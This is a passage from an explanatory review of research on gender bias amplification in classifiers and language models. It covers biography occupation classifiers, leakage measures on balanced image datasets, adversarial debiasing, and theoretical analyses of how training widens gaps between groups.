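Text allows a more direct test, because researchers can remove or swap the words that indicate gender. For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. They removed each biography's opening sentence, which named the occupation, and trained three kinds of classifier to predict the occupation from the remaining text. One used only which words were present, another averaged numerical representations of the words, and the third was a neural network that processed them in order. The researchers labelled each person's gender using the pronouns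 in the biography.

The three classifiers recognized women better in occupations with more women and men better in occupations with more men. For each classifier, the difference between the shares of women and men recognized correctly in an occupation correlated with the occupation's gender ratio, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.86.

De-Arteaga and colleagues then derived how this compounds an imbalance. Let π be women's share of an occupation, and let T_w and T_m be the shares of its women and men whom the classifier recognizes. Among the people it recognizes correctly,

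women / men = [π / (1 − π)] × [T_w / T_m]

The first factor is the original ratio of women to men. If women are the minority and T_w is smaller than T_m, the second factor makes the ratio more unequal. For instance, women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. The word-based classifier recognized 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male ones. Women's share of the correctly recognized surgeons was therefore

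(0.146 × 0.545) / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) = 11.6%

The calculation leaves out people whom the classifier wrongly labels as surgeons, so it does not yet show amplification in the strict sense. Of 1,000 surgeons, the classifier recognizes about 80 women and 606 men. If it also labeled 200 people from other occupations as surgeons, and a quarter of them were women, women's share of those labeled surgeons would return to 14.6%. The calculation does describe what would happen if an employer used the classifier to find surgeons and later discarded the people who weren't surgeons. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated repeated rounds, in which the people recognized in one round became the candidates for the next, and found that the imbalance kept growing.

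To test whether the classifiers used gender words, the researchers removed first names from the test biographies and swapped words such as "he" and "she". This changed the prediction for 5.5% of the biographies with the word-based classifier, 12.2% with the averaging classifier and 4.6% with the neural network. For example, the prediction for some female surgeons changed from "professor" or "physician" to "surgeon" when their biographies used male words.

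Next they trained classifiers on biographies without names, pronouns or titles. The differences in recognition shrank but did not disappear, and their correlations with the gender ratio were still 0.71 to 0.74. In a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, a new classifier could still guess a person's gender from the remaining words 65.5% to 68.2% of the time. The most useful words included "women", "husband" and "mother". The neural network also gave more weight to "women" when predicting occupations if it was trained without the explicit gender words, which suggests that it was using "women" as a substitute for them.

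However, a correlation with the gender ratio would appear even if a classifier used gender exactly as much as the data warrants. If a biography fits a nurse and a surgeon equally well, "she" is good evidence for "nurse", and the most accurate classifier would use it. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that men and women in the same occupation may have different specialties, so some of the remaining differences could come from the content of the biographies rather than gender itself.

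### Attorneys and paralegals

In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (October 2026), Matton, Picard and colleagues controlled the strength of the correlation between gender and profession. They took biographies of attorneys and paralegals from the *Bias in Bios* collection and rewrote those that named the profession outright. Only 173 of the 1,146 paralegals in the original training data are men. To get the proportions they wanted, they had a language model change only the names, pronouns and other signs of gender in some biographies.

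They then trained six language models, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, to tell the two occupations apart. In different versions of the training data, men were 50%, 75% or 95% of the attorneys and women were the same share of the paralegals. They reversed the proportions in the test data, so a model trained on 95% male attorneys was tested on 95% female ones.

The score, known as AUROC, is the probability that a model gives a random paralegal a higher chance of being a paralegal than it gives a random attorney. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Matton and colleagues trained one version of each model to predict every word of the example and another to predict only the answer. The last column of the table is a rough estimate for an ideal model that uses gender exactly as much as the training data warrants.

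| Men among attorneys in training | Trained on every word | Trained on the answer only | Ideal model (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.949 | 0.950 | 0.95 |
| 75% | 0.878 | 0.837 | 0.89 |
| 95% | 0.271 | 0.378 | 0.48 |

With the strongest correlation, the models did much worse than guessing because they judged mostly by gender. They had still learned to infer occupation from the rest of the text, but gender outweighed that evidence. When Matton and colleagues gave a model both a male and a female version of each biography and averaged its answers, the scores rose from 0.271 to 0.913 and from 0.378 to 0.945.

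That does not prove that the models relied on gender too much. Matton and colleagues derive how much an ideal model should change its answer with gender. If gender and the rest of the biography are unrelated within each occupation, then

odds of "paralegal" = odds from the rest of the text × P(gender | paralegal) / P(gender | attorney)

If 95% of the attorneys in the training data are male and 95% of the paralegals are female, a female name should multiply the odds of "paralegal" over "attorney" by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and a male name should divide them by 19. An ideal model would therefore also do badly on test data with the proportions reversed.

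The estimates in the table use this formula and assume that the evidence from the rest of the text follows two bell curves, far enough apart to give the score of 0.949 that the models reached with equal numbers. The estimates are sensitive to how well a model reads the rest of the text. If that evidence alone gives a score of 0.913, as it did for the models trained on every word, the ideal score after the reversal falls to about 0.28, almost exactly what these models scored. For the models trained only on the answer, the same calculation gives about 0.46, but they scored 0.378, which suggests that they relied on gender somewhat more than they should have. A difference of this size could also come from the assumption about bell curves, or from chance, since Matton and colleagues trained each version only once.

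The experiment cannot show much amplification either. When 95% of the women in the training data are paralegals, a model can raise that share by at most five points on similar data. Matton and colleagues did test the models on data with the original proportions, where those trained on every word scored 0.988, but did not report what share of the women the models labeled as paralegals.

### Is the correlation to blame?

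One objection is that models learn a gender shortcut only because the data contains the correlation. Some evidence supports this. When each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, Matton and colleagues' models had no gender shortcut to learn and scored about 0.95. In Sagawa and colleagues' simulations, using larger models did no harm when the groups were equal in size. On this view, a model that learns a correlation is doing what training is meant to achieve, and whoever supplied the data is at fault.

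But the same data permits several solutions, and training selects one of them. In Puli and colleagues' artificial data, the clearest example, a model that uses only the perfect cue fits all 1,000 training examples, and so does a model that uses the shortcut and memorizes the exceptions. Nothing in the examples favors the second model. Training produces it because of the loss, and a loss that encourages equal margins produces the first instead. Geirhos and colleagues make the general point that data alone rarely determines which solution a model learns, so the result also depends on the architecture and loss. The 20-point differences on CelebA from changing only the learning rate and weight decay suggest that this also happens with real photographs.

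This reply is strongest when some other cue determines the label. Puli and colleagues assume that hair color does so in CelebA. This is an idealization, because annotators may have disagreed about dark blond hair or judged it differently for men and women. The reply is weaker for biographies, many of which could describe more than one occupation. A model that ignored gender would make more errors on data like its training data, so the data justifies some reliance on gender. The data can also limit how much training affects the result. Puli and colleagues' proof requires the exceptions to be fewer than a tenth of the examples, and a model has to memorize more of them as their number grows. A correlation in the data is therefore necessary for a shortcut, but the value of *s* depends on both the correlation and the training.

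### Which tests show that a model uses gender

Several common findings are consistent with models using gender as a shortcut but don't prove that they do. Errors that follow the gender ratio, as in *Bias in Bios*, could also come from a model that uses gender correctly or from real differences in the text. Finding that a model represents gender internally isn't enough either. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with medical images, using age instead of gender. The paper's skin-disease model encoded patients' ages, acne patients in its training data were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the model missed acne more often in older patients. Together, these findings look like evidence of an age shortcut.

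To test whether the model used age as a shortcut, they trained many versions of it that encoded age more or less strongly. If it did, the versions that encoded age more strongly should have been less fair. They found no significant relationship, although the result (p = 0.07) does not rule out a weak one. The same test did find an age shortcut in models trained to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. The effect was weak with the original data, strong when the researchers increased the correlation between age and disease, and undetectable when they removed it.

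Editing the signs of gender in an input gives better evidence, because if nothing else changes, any change in the answer must come from the edit. De-Arteaga and colleagues changed only these signs when they swapped pronouns, as did Matton and colleagues when they rewrote biographies. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) put 470 first names into the same biographies and asked four language models for the person's occupation. Feminine names often made the models more likely to choose occupations with more women, and masculine names had the opposite effect. An and colleagues also measured how feminine each name was in the models' internal representations, but these measurements corresponded only weakly to the models' biased answers. This is another reason not to assume that a model uses gender just because it represents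 gender.

A swap shows that a model uses gender but not that it uses gender too much. To show that, researchers must compare the model with the best possible classifier, which Hermann and colleagues could calculate because they had made the data themselves. With real data, researchers can remove the cue, retrain the model and see whether its accuracy falls. When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed names, pronouns and titles from the biographies, the retrained classifiers were about as accurate as before, and the differences between men and women were smaller. These words had therefore changed up to 12% of the original classifiers' answers while adding almost nothing to their accuracy. This is the strongest evidence here that models rely on gender more than they need to, though it concerns how well they recognize the men and women in each occupation, not the rates they predict.

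## Does balancing the data remove the amplification?

If unequal counts alone caused amplification, a model trained on equal counts should show none. Suppose half of the people with each label are women. A model that can't make out a cook's gender then has no majority to guess, and a model that can't tell whether someone is cooking can't use the person's gender as a clue. The forced-answer and shortcut explanations therefore both predict that amplification will disappear.

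Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) ran this test on COCO and imSitu in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*. They needed a new measure because the 2017 study's measure cannot detect amplification in balanced data. By the new measure, balancing the labels hardly changed the amplification.

### Dataset leakage and model leakage

The new measure uses leakage, which is how well a person's gender can be guessed from labels that do not include it. In COCO, for example, photographs of plates show more women than men, so the label "plate" is a clue to gender.

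To measure dataset leakage, Wang and colleagues trained an attacker to guess gender from a photograph's true labels. If Y_i stands for the labels of photograph i, g_i for the recorded gender and f for the attacker, dataset leakage is

λ_D = (1 / |D|) Σ 1[f(Y_i) = g_i]

The bracket is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, and |D| is the number of photographs, so λ_D is the share of correct guesses. The attacker's data contain equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Model leakage, λ_M, is the share of correct guesses by a second attacker, which predicts gender from the model's outputs instead of the true labels.

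An inaccurate model reveals less about gender simply because its answers are noisy, so Wang and colleagues flipped true labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the model, a correction that DPA later adopted. They measured accuracy by F1, a score that falls both when a model misses labels and when it adds wrong ones. Amplification is then

Δ = λ_M(a) − λ_D(a)

where λ_D(a) is the leakage from labels with accuracy a. In COCO, the attacker guessed gender correctly from 67.7% of the true labels, but from only 60.5% after random flips had lowered their F1 to the model's 53.8 out of 100. From the model's outputs, the second attacker was right 70.5% of the time. The amplification was the difference between 70.5 and 60.5, or 9.9 points before rounding.

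### Equal numbers of men and women

To balance the data, Wang and colleagues discarded photographs until neither gender appeared with any label more than α times as often as the other. This was easy in imSitu, where each photograph has one activity. In COCO, removing a photograph changes the counts for several objects at once, and the closest they could get to α = 1 was 1.08. They then trained networks to predict the objects or the activity, but not gender.

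| Training data | Photographs | Dataset leakage | Adjusted for accuracy | Model leakage | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 67.7 | 60.5 | 70.5 | 9.9 |
| COCO, α = 2 | 15,473 | 56.8 | 54.7 | 64.5 | 9.7 |
| COCO, α = 1 | 6,156 | 53.2 | 52.9 | 63.2 | 10.4 |
| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 68.3 | 56.5 | 76.9 | 20.5 |
| imSitu, α = 2 | 19,149 | 68.2 | 55.7 | 75.5 | 19.7 |
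| imSitu, α = 1 | 14,684 | 54.0 | 53.2 | 74.8 | 21.6 |

Balancing cut dataset leakage by more than 14 points in both COCO and imSitu. Model leakage fell by only 7 points in COCO and 2 in imSitu, about as much as the adjusted dataset leakage did, so the amplification hardly changed. The networks' outputs still revealed gender in the balanced sets, even though the true labels revealed almost nothing about it.

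One reason to doubt that balancing achieved so little is that it also shrank the training sets. COCO lost almost three-quarters of its photographs, and the network's F1 fell from 53.8 to 42.9. Hall and colleagues found that the size of the training set can raise or lower amplification. Wang and colleagues report no results for an unbalanced set of the same reduced size, so harm from having less data could have offset a benefit from balancing.

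The two attackers also received different kinds of input. The dataset attacker got only the presence or absence of each label, while the model attacker got the network's raw score for every possible label. These scores can contain traces of gender too faint to change a final answer, such as a slightly higher score for "tie". Part of the measured amplification may therefore come from the richer input.

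Later results give some support to this suspicion. Tokas and colleagues applied the leakage measure to a vision transformer trained on 6,156 balanced COCO photographs and obtained at most 0.003, whereas Wang and colleagues' result corresponds to about 0.10. For nine networks trained on balanced imSitu photographs, the measure was practically zero. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different networks and may have scored their attackers differently. But the size of the effect on balanced data clearly depends on how researchers measure it.

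### Differences that nobody labeled

Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining amplification to unlabeled features that correlate with gender, like the hairnets in the earlier example. They give the example of children, who may appear often in images of cooking, and more often with women than with men.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a collection shows 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and 100 of each are cooking. Children appear with 300 of the women and 100 of the men, and 20% of the people with a child are cooking. That accounts for 80 cooks, and the other 120 are 7.5% of the 1,600 people without a child. A model that looked only for children would then give these average probabilities of cooking:

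- for women, 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 7.5% = 11.25%
- for men, 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 7.5% = 8.75%

The labels contain no gender gap, but the model produces one of 2.5 points without using gender at all.

The best argument for still blaming the data is that equal label counts do not make a dataset neutral, so any remaining amplification may come from the photographs. In COCO, combinations of labels can hide an imbalance. Each imSitu photograph has only one activity, so the imbalance there would have to be in something nobody labeled.

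Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, showed how many such differences exist. They removed or covered parts of photographs and, for each change, trained a new network to tell photographs labeled "female" from those labeled "male". They scored each network by AUROC, given as a percentage, so guessing scores 50%.

| What the network could use (COCO) | Score |
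|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 93.4% |
| The person on a black background | 92.7% |
| The background, with the person's outline filled in | 79.6% |
| A list of the labeled objects | 75.4% |
| The person's silhouette | 74.8% |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
| Only the rectangle's size and position | 58.0% |
| The average red, green and blue of the photograph | 58.0% |

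A model given only the three numbers for a photograph's average color still predicted the gender label better than guessing, probably because many photographs of men show grassy sports fields, while many photographs of women are close-ups. People labeled female filled 18% of the image on average, compared with 13% for people labeled male. When Meister and colleagues shrank the photographs to 28 by 28 pixels, the network still scored 61.9% in color but only 51.9% in grayscale, so at that size it relied almost entirely on color.

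Repeating the covering experiments on data with equal numbers of men and women gave similar results. The cues were also present outside COCO, since a network trained on COCO with rectangles over the people scored 60.7% on OpenImages, another large collection.

Removing the objects most indicative of gender did not solve the problem. A classifier given only the presence or absence of 30 randomly chosen object types still scored 66.8%. Meister and colleagues conclude that removing all such cues is largely infeasible, since a network needs some of them to recognize the objects.

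These experiments show that the cues exist and that a network can learn them when it is trained to predict gender. Meister and colleagues caution that a network trained for another task may not learn them. In Tokas and colleagues' covering experiment, the network guessed gender from a background that included unlabeled cues of this kind, such as a skier's skis and poles.

### Training a model to hide gender

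If nobody can remove the cues from the photographs, a model might still learn not to use them. Wang and colleagues tried this with adversarial training. They attached a second network, the critic, which tries to guess gender from the main network's internal representation of a photograph. The main network learns to do its own task while making the critic fail:

main network's loss = task loss − w × critic's loss

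The weight w sets how much accuracy the main network can lose in order to remove clues to gender. The critic keeps training too, so the main network has to remove new clues as the critic learns to use them.

This worked best at the network's last convolutional layer, just before it predicts labels. On the original COCO photographs, amplification fell from 9.9 to 4.6 points, while F1 fell by only 1.2. On imSitu, amplification fell from 20.5 to 6.6 points and F1 fell by 2.3. Covering people was less effective. Blacking out faces in COCO reduced amplification only to 9.3 points. Blacking out a rectangle around each person reduced it to 5.3, but F1 fell to 41.8, partly because the rectangles also hid objects.

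Adversarial training on the balanced photographs reduced amplification from 10.4 to 2.5 points in COCO and from 21.6 to 4.6 in imSitu. The photographs and labels were the same, so about three-quarters of the measured excess depended on how Wang and colleagues trained the network, which is evidence against blaming only the data. However, the method trains a network to defeat a gender guesser, and leakage measures how well a gender guesser does, so improvement on this measure is unsurprising. The F1 also fell by about four points in each collection, which suggests that the training removed some useful information.

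Meister and colleagues examined a version of this method that deletes pixels from the image, and found that 76.8% of the deleted pixels were in the background. People fill less than a fifth of a typical photograph, so the deletions were still somewhat concentrated on them, but the method also erased about 20% of the background. This version was the weakest of Wang and colleagues' three, with an amplification of 8.0 points in COCO. The more successful version deletes no pixels, so the 76.8% figure does not directly apply to it.

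### The same scene with a man and a woman

A stricter way to balance a collection is to show every scene once with a man and once with a woman. Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) did this for COCO in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*. They cut the people out of the photographs and had an image generator paint in a man or a woman. They made 30 versions for each gender and kept the one for each that best matched the instructions and the original objects and colors. The background was then the same for both genders, including anything in it that nobody had labeled.

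They compared this with two ordinary ways of balancing the labels: sub-sampling, which discards photographs, and over-sampling, which repeats some. They tested all networks on real photographs. The table shows how much more information about gender a network's outputs leaked than the true labels did, averaged over five training runs.

| Training data | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|
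| Original | 13.4 | 14.3 | 18.2 |
| Sub-sampled | 12.2 | 11.6 | 18.2 |
| Over-sampled | 9.7 | 10.5 | 13.7 |
| Every scene with both genders | 7.5 | 8.4 | 8.2 |

Sub-sampling, the method Wang and colleagues had used, again had little effect. Over-sampling, which balances the labels without discarding photographs, reduced leakage by about a quarter in each network. This makes it more likely that losing data hid part of the benefit of balancing in the earlier study. Hirota and colleagues also suggest that sub-sampling makes a network rely more on the remaining features.

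Painting both genders into every scene reduced leakage by 41% to 55%, and ResNet-50 was almost as accurate as before. Unlabeled differences in the original photographs therefore explain a large part of the leakage that remains after ordinary balancing.

The rest could come from the model or from imperfections in the test. The painted pairs were not identical, as human raters found the objects near the person similar to the original in only 57% of the selected pictures, and their colors similar in 46%. The real test photographs still differ by gender, too. If a network wrongly reports a sports ball on any grassy field, and more men than women stand on grass, its mistakes will reveal gender even if it learned nothing about gender in training.

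Balancing can also introduce a new cue for gender. Hirota and colleagues kept the real photographs and added painted pictures only of the missing gender. Most of the originals showed men, so most of the additions showed women, and the networks learned to associate traces of the painting process with women. When the researchers repainted a random body part, such as a hand, in each test photograph, ResNet-50's ratio of "man" to "woman" answers dropped from 3.7 to 1.5, although the people's genders had not changed.

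### What a model learned before balancing

Developers usually start with a network that has already been trained on other data. Wang and colleagues started with networks trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and balanced only the data used in the last stage of training. A gender difference learned from ImageNet could remain after that stage.

*What You Train Is What You Get* (2026) compares two ways of representing recordings in software that detects fake speech, using the same gender-balanced training data for each. Balancing neutralized the gender bias when the software used spectrograms, which record a sound's frequencies over time. It did not remove the bias when the software used representations from WavLM-Base+, a model already trained on speech, which encode the speaker's gender across 768 numbers. The study measured differences in how well the detectors worked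 for men and women, not amplification.

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) balanced the data throughout training. They trained more than 150 versions of CLIP, each on a billion pairs of images and captions. Removing the correlation between perceived gender and occupation meant discarding only about 10% of the examples. Balancing reduced both the models' general tendency to favor "man" and their associations between gender and occupations, but the researchers judge it insufficient to make the models behave fairly in later uses.

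They also switched some models between original and balanced data partway through training. A model's overall gender lean depended mostly on whichever data came last, even if that was only 10% of the training. The links between gender and occupations depended on the total time spent on balanced data, whether it came first or last. Training briefly on balanced data at the end should therefore correct a model's overall lean better than its stereotypes.

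A third version also removed correlations between gender and things that might stand in for an occupation, such as computers and briefcases. This further reduced the general lean but weakened the effect on occupations, probably because the balancing procedure could not meet so many requirements at once. Adding labels for the hidden differences therefore does not fully solve the problem either.

Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, removed gender words instead of balancing them. They took trained models from three families, LXMERT, ALBEF and BLIP, and trained them for one more pass through captioned images. A caption such as "A woman walking her dog" became "A person walking their dog", but the photographs still showed people's gender. The researchers raised the chance of using a caption's neutral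 version from 15% to 100% during the pass, because a sudden change might have erased what the models had already learned.

Cabello and colleagues first hid the gender words in captions and had the models fill them in. They scored the results with Wang and Russakovsky's measure, in the direction from objects to gender. After the neutral pass, the LXMERT models' scores were closer to zero, which means these models reproduced the associations in their data more exactly. In one case, the distance from zero fell from 0.036 to 0.001. The results for ALBEF were mixed.

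The researchers then trained the models further for practical tasks, such as answering questions about pictures. None of the models amplified bias in question answering, with or without the neutral pass, and the pass had no consistent effect on their scores. On one set of questions, it lowered ALBEF's score and raised BLIP's. On some tasks, it narrowed most models' differences in accuracy between questions about men, women and people of unstated gender. These results, most of which come from single training runs, suggest that neutral data can make a model's accuracy more equal across groups without changing how much the model exaggerates a stereotype.

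### Data with no hidden differences

Every collection of real photographs in these experiments contained some gender differences, so none can show whether a model would create a difference where the data had none. Hall and colleagues' artificial data come closer to testing this. Their networks showed no amplification when inversion was equally common in both classes, and because the inversion was random, there was no hidden difference to learn. This supports the view that amplification requires some difference in the data, though inversion is a much simpler attribute than gender.

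The balanced photographs show that this difference need not appear in the label counts. The adversarial results indicate that training also affects how much a model uses the difference. But leakage doesn't measure the direction of a bias, because an attacker can guess gender equally well from outputs that follow a stereotype and from outputs that reverse it. Wang and colleagues' 10 and 21 points therefore show that the networks' outputs contained extra information about gender, not that the networks labeled more women as cooking.

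## What does the mathematics of training predict?

Experiments can show that training affects amplification without showing why. Some researchers have studied the equations that describe training to find the reason. To make the equations solvable, they replace the network with a much simpler model or make strong assumptions about the data. Their results are exact for the simplified case but provide only tentative evidence about real networks.

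"Amplification" also refers to different quantities in the four analyses. The first concerns predicted rates, as in the cooking example, while the other three concern how well a model does on each group.

### Many weak features

Leino, Black and colleagues, in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, consider a classifier h that sorts inputs x into two classes, 0 and 1. They define its amplification as

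B = E[h(x) − y]

where y is the true class and E is the average over new examples. B is the predicted share of class 1 minus its true share. Gender does not appear in the formula, and none of their experiments ask a model to predict it. But if every input is a photograph of a cook and class 1 is "woman", B is the predicted rate minus the training rate.

They first calculate B for the most accurate possible classifier. They assume that each feature (a measurable property of the input) follows a bell curve within each class, independently of the other features. Let p be the true share of class 1, and D the distance between the averages of the two classes relative to the spread within each. Then

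B = 1 − p − (1 − p)·Φ(β + D/2) − p·Φ(β − D/2)

with β = −log(p / (1 − p)) / D. Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The classifier weighs the features against the overall share of each class, and the smaller D is, the more often the overall share decides the answer. With p at 67%, B is about 3 points when D is 2, 12 points when D is 1, and 17 points, the figure for cooking, when D is 0.76. At that distance even the best classifier is right only about 70% of the time. For a real dataset on diabetes, the formula gives about 9 points, and Leino and colleagues measured 8.

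This part of the amplification is a version of the forced-answer explanation. Leino and colleagues' second effect comes from training itself. To isolate it, they created data with equally common classes, for which the best classifier favors neither class. Each class had one strong feature pointing to it, and many weak features all pointed to class 1. Every feature's average differed by the same amount between the classes, but the weak features varied more within each class. They then trained logistic regressions, which multiply each feature by a weight, add a constant and turn the total into a probability. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting a model in many small steps, each based on a few examples.

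The trained models gave the weak features too much weight and predicted class 1 too often. The first step of training shows how this can happen. The best weight for a feature is the difference between its averages in the two classes, divided by its variance (a measure of spread), so weak features should get small weights. But if all the weights start at zero, the first step changes each one in proportion to the difference in averages alone, so a weak feature gets as much weight as a strong one. The constant stays at zero because the classes are equally common. With k weak features, the average total is then proportional to k + 1 for class 1 and to −1 for class 0.

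One of the experiments had 1,000 weak features. After the first training step, a model trained on this data would classify almost all class 1 examples correctly but do little better than chance on class 0, so it would predict class 1 for about 75% of examples. The fully trained models predicted class 1 for 74%.

With more data, later steps correct the weights. In simulations with 100, 500 and 1,000 training examples, the lean grew with the number of weak features and shrank as the training set grew. The lean also depended on the training method. A support vector machine, another simple classifier, leaned as much as logistic regression when Leino and colleagues trained it with SGD, but very little when they used a different method on the same kind of data.

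They checked the idea on a deep network that labeled CelebA faces as "attractive" or not. The classes were almost equally common, but the network predicted the larger one 7.7 percentage points too often. When the researchers removed the weakest features from its last layer, the excess fell to 0.2 points and accuracy rose from 79.6% to 79.9%. The fall is unsurprising because they had searched for the cutoff that left the smallest excess, but the accuracy shows that the network could classify faces just as well without these features. A difference in the number of features favoring each class cannot explain the excess here, because the features were split almost evenly between the classes.

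The theory is relevant to models that predict gender from many weak cues, such as the colors and backgrounds that Meister and colleagues found in COCO. It might partly explain why the COCO model predicts "man" too often, though Leino and colleagues did not test this.

### Accuracy gaps and predicted rates

A model can be less accurate for one gender without exaggerating any difference in rates, and the reverse is also possible. Both quantities depend on FP and FN, the false-positive and false-negative rates in the earlier formula for amplification. If the accuracy gap is women's accuracy minus men's, that formula becomes

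amplification = accuracy gap + 2 × (FP for women − FP for men)

Two hypothetical models show how much the quantities can differ. In the data for both, women have the label more often than men.

| | Errors among women | Errors among men | Accuracy gap | Increase in the rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.5% FP, 2.5% FN | 7.5% FP, 7.5% FN | 10 points | 0 |
| Model B | 5% FP | 5% FN | 0 | 10 points |

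Model A is less accurate for men but labels the right number of them. Model B is equally accurate for both genders, but all its errors follow the stereotype. A theory of accuracy gaps therefore predicts amplification in the strict sense only if it also predicts the direction of the errors.

### Training on each group alone

A model may be less accurate for a group simply because that group is harder to classify. To find out whether training makes the difference worse, Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, first train one model on group A alone and another on group B alone. The difference between their accuracies on new examples is the estimated gap, d̃. They then train a single model on both groups and measure the observed gap, d. The amplification factor is

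k = d / d̃

Suppose the separate models are right 95% of the time for group A and 85% for group B, while the joint model is right 95% and 83% of the time. The gap is 10 points with separate models and 12 with the joint model, so k is 12/10, or 1.2. A value above 1 means that joint training widened the gap.

In their main experiment, the groups were pairs of image categories from CIFAR-100. A ResNet-18 network could easily tell flowers from aquatic mammals but had more trouble telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores. Bell and Sagun combined the two pairs into one task with two answers, each covering one category from the easy pair and one from the hard pair. Both pairs had the same number of images and the same mix of answers, so neither a shortage of examples nor a correlation between group and answer could cause a gap.

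The joint network learned the easy pair faster. It eventually classified every training image correctly, but on new images it was still less accurate for the hard pair, and by a wider margin than separate training had predicted. Across 30 such tasks, k was 1.19 for ResNet-18 and 0.84 for LeNet, a small, older network. Bell and Sagun suggest that the simpler models may have narrowed the gap because they did poorly on everything.

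Since both measurements use the same examples and the same type of network, the difference between d and d̃ must come from training on the groups together. The ratio k isolates what joint training adds to the estimated gap, but that gap itself depends on the model's design as well as the data. Bell and Sagun found that which pairs are hard to tell apart varies from model to model, and that the distance between two categories' average images barely predicts this difficulty.

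They tried the design on FairFace, a collection of face photographs labeled for perceived age, race and gender. They ignored the gender labels, gave each racial group the same number of photographs and the same mix of ages, and trained ResNet-18 to guess age. The network was least accurate for faces labeled Black, and joint training widened nearly all the gaps between this group and the others. But it narrowed every gap between faces labeled white and the other groups, so joint training on balanced data can either widen or narrow gaps.

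Bell and Sagun's result is compatible with that of Hall and colleagues, who found no amplification when group and class were unrelated. Hall and colleagues measured predicted rates, and because the rates in their data were equal, there was no inequality to exaggerate. Accuracy can still differ between groups when the rates are equal. The experiments therefore give a reason to expect a model to be less accurate for one gender, even in balanced data, if that gender is harder to classify, but they do not show that the model's answers will follow a stereotype.

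### A model that researchers can solve

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) turn this design into equations in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*. They use ridge regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features and penalizes large weights. The data come from two groups, each with its own rule for labels and its own pattern of spread in the features, which follow bell curves. The labels also contain random noise with variance σ². The researchers vary the model's size by passing the features through a layer of random weights, where a wider layer means more parameters. The resulting model resembles a network with one hidden layer, but lacks the nonlinear step that lets real networks learn complicated patterns.

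The error R for a group is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the true rule. Their measure of amplification is the ratio

ADD = |R₂(joint) − R₁(joint)| / |R₂(separate) − R₁(separate)|

where the numbers refer to the two groups. It works like Bell and Sagun's k, but uses errors instead of accuracy. Subramonian and colleagues derive each error for very large numbers of examples, features and parameters, keeping the ratios between them fixed. The full solution involves six unknown quantities that a computer usually has to find, but one special case gives a short formula:

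ADD = c / |c − 1|

Here c is the noise in group 2's labels divided by the noise in group 1's. The groups are the same size, there is almost no penalty, and group 1's variation is concentrated in a few features while group 2's is spread over many.

Suppose each group has five examples for every two features, and the noise variance σ² is 1 in group 1 and 2 in group 2, so c = 2. A model trained on one group has an error of σ² · (0.4 / 0.6).

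| | Error for group 1 | Error for group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Joint model | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The gap doubles, as the formula predicts. Most features vary so much more in group 2 than in group 1 that group 2's examples determine their weights in the joint model. Group 1's values on those features are close to zero, so small errors in the weights hardly affect the predictions for group 1. A model trained only on group 1 can't learn these weights well because the features vary too little.

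In this case, amplification harms neither group. Group 2's error is unchanged, and the gap grows only because the extra data lowers group 1's error. The formula also gives an infinite ratio when the groups are equally noisy, because the gap between the separate models is then zero. A large ratio therefore does not show that a group is worse off, and readers also need the four errors used to calculate it.

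Training one model on both groups can also reduce the disparity between them when the groups have the same features and the same rule. Subramonian and colleagues colored handwritten digits red or green at random and trained a convolutional network to tell 0–4 from 5–9. They gave 5% of the red training digits and 25% of the green ones the wrong label. Models trained separately on each color differed substantially in error because the green labels were so unreliable, but a joint model did about equally well on both colors. The theory predicts this because the joint model can learn a rule from the cleaner red labels that also works for green digits. The short formula would have given a ratio of 1.25 for this amount of noise, so disparities can grow or shrink under unequal noise, depending on how the groups' features vary.

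The other factors also interact:

- **Model size.** When there are more features than training examples, amplification peaks where the number of parameters equals the number of examples, and it persists in larger models. With fewer features than examples, a larger model usually has a smaller gap, except when the two numbers are close.
- **Regularization and training time.** A strong penalty, which acts much like a short training run, keeps the ratio near 1. As the penalty weakens, the ratio rises above 1 in models with more parameters than examples and falls below 1 in smaller models.
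- **Group size.** In a test with 90% of the examples in one group, the smaller group had extra features that did not vary at all in the larger one, so the larger group's examples held no information about how to weight them. For some settings, the smaller group's error stayed higher however large the model became.

The equations closely matched simulations with only 400 examples. The simulations used artificial data that met the theory's assumptions, so they confirm the calculations but don't show that the theory applies to photographs or text. Subramonian and colleagues point out that a model with random first-layer weights often cannot learn even a single nonlinear unit of a real network, so amplification may work differently in such networks. Their theory could apply to gender if, for example, annotators judged a label less reliably for men than for women. But it predicts errors for a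 numerical output, so it cannot show whether a classifier would label too many women as cooking.

### The majority first

Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, make fewer assumptions about the model. They split the quantity that training minimizes into the majority's part and the minority's part:

L(θ) = L₁(θ) + L₀(θ)

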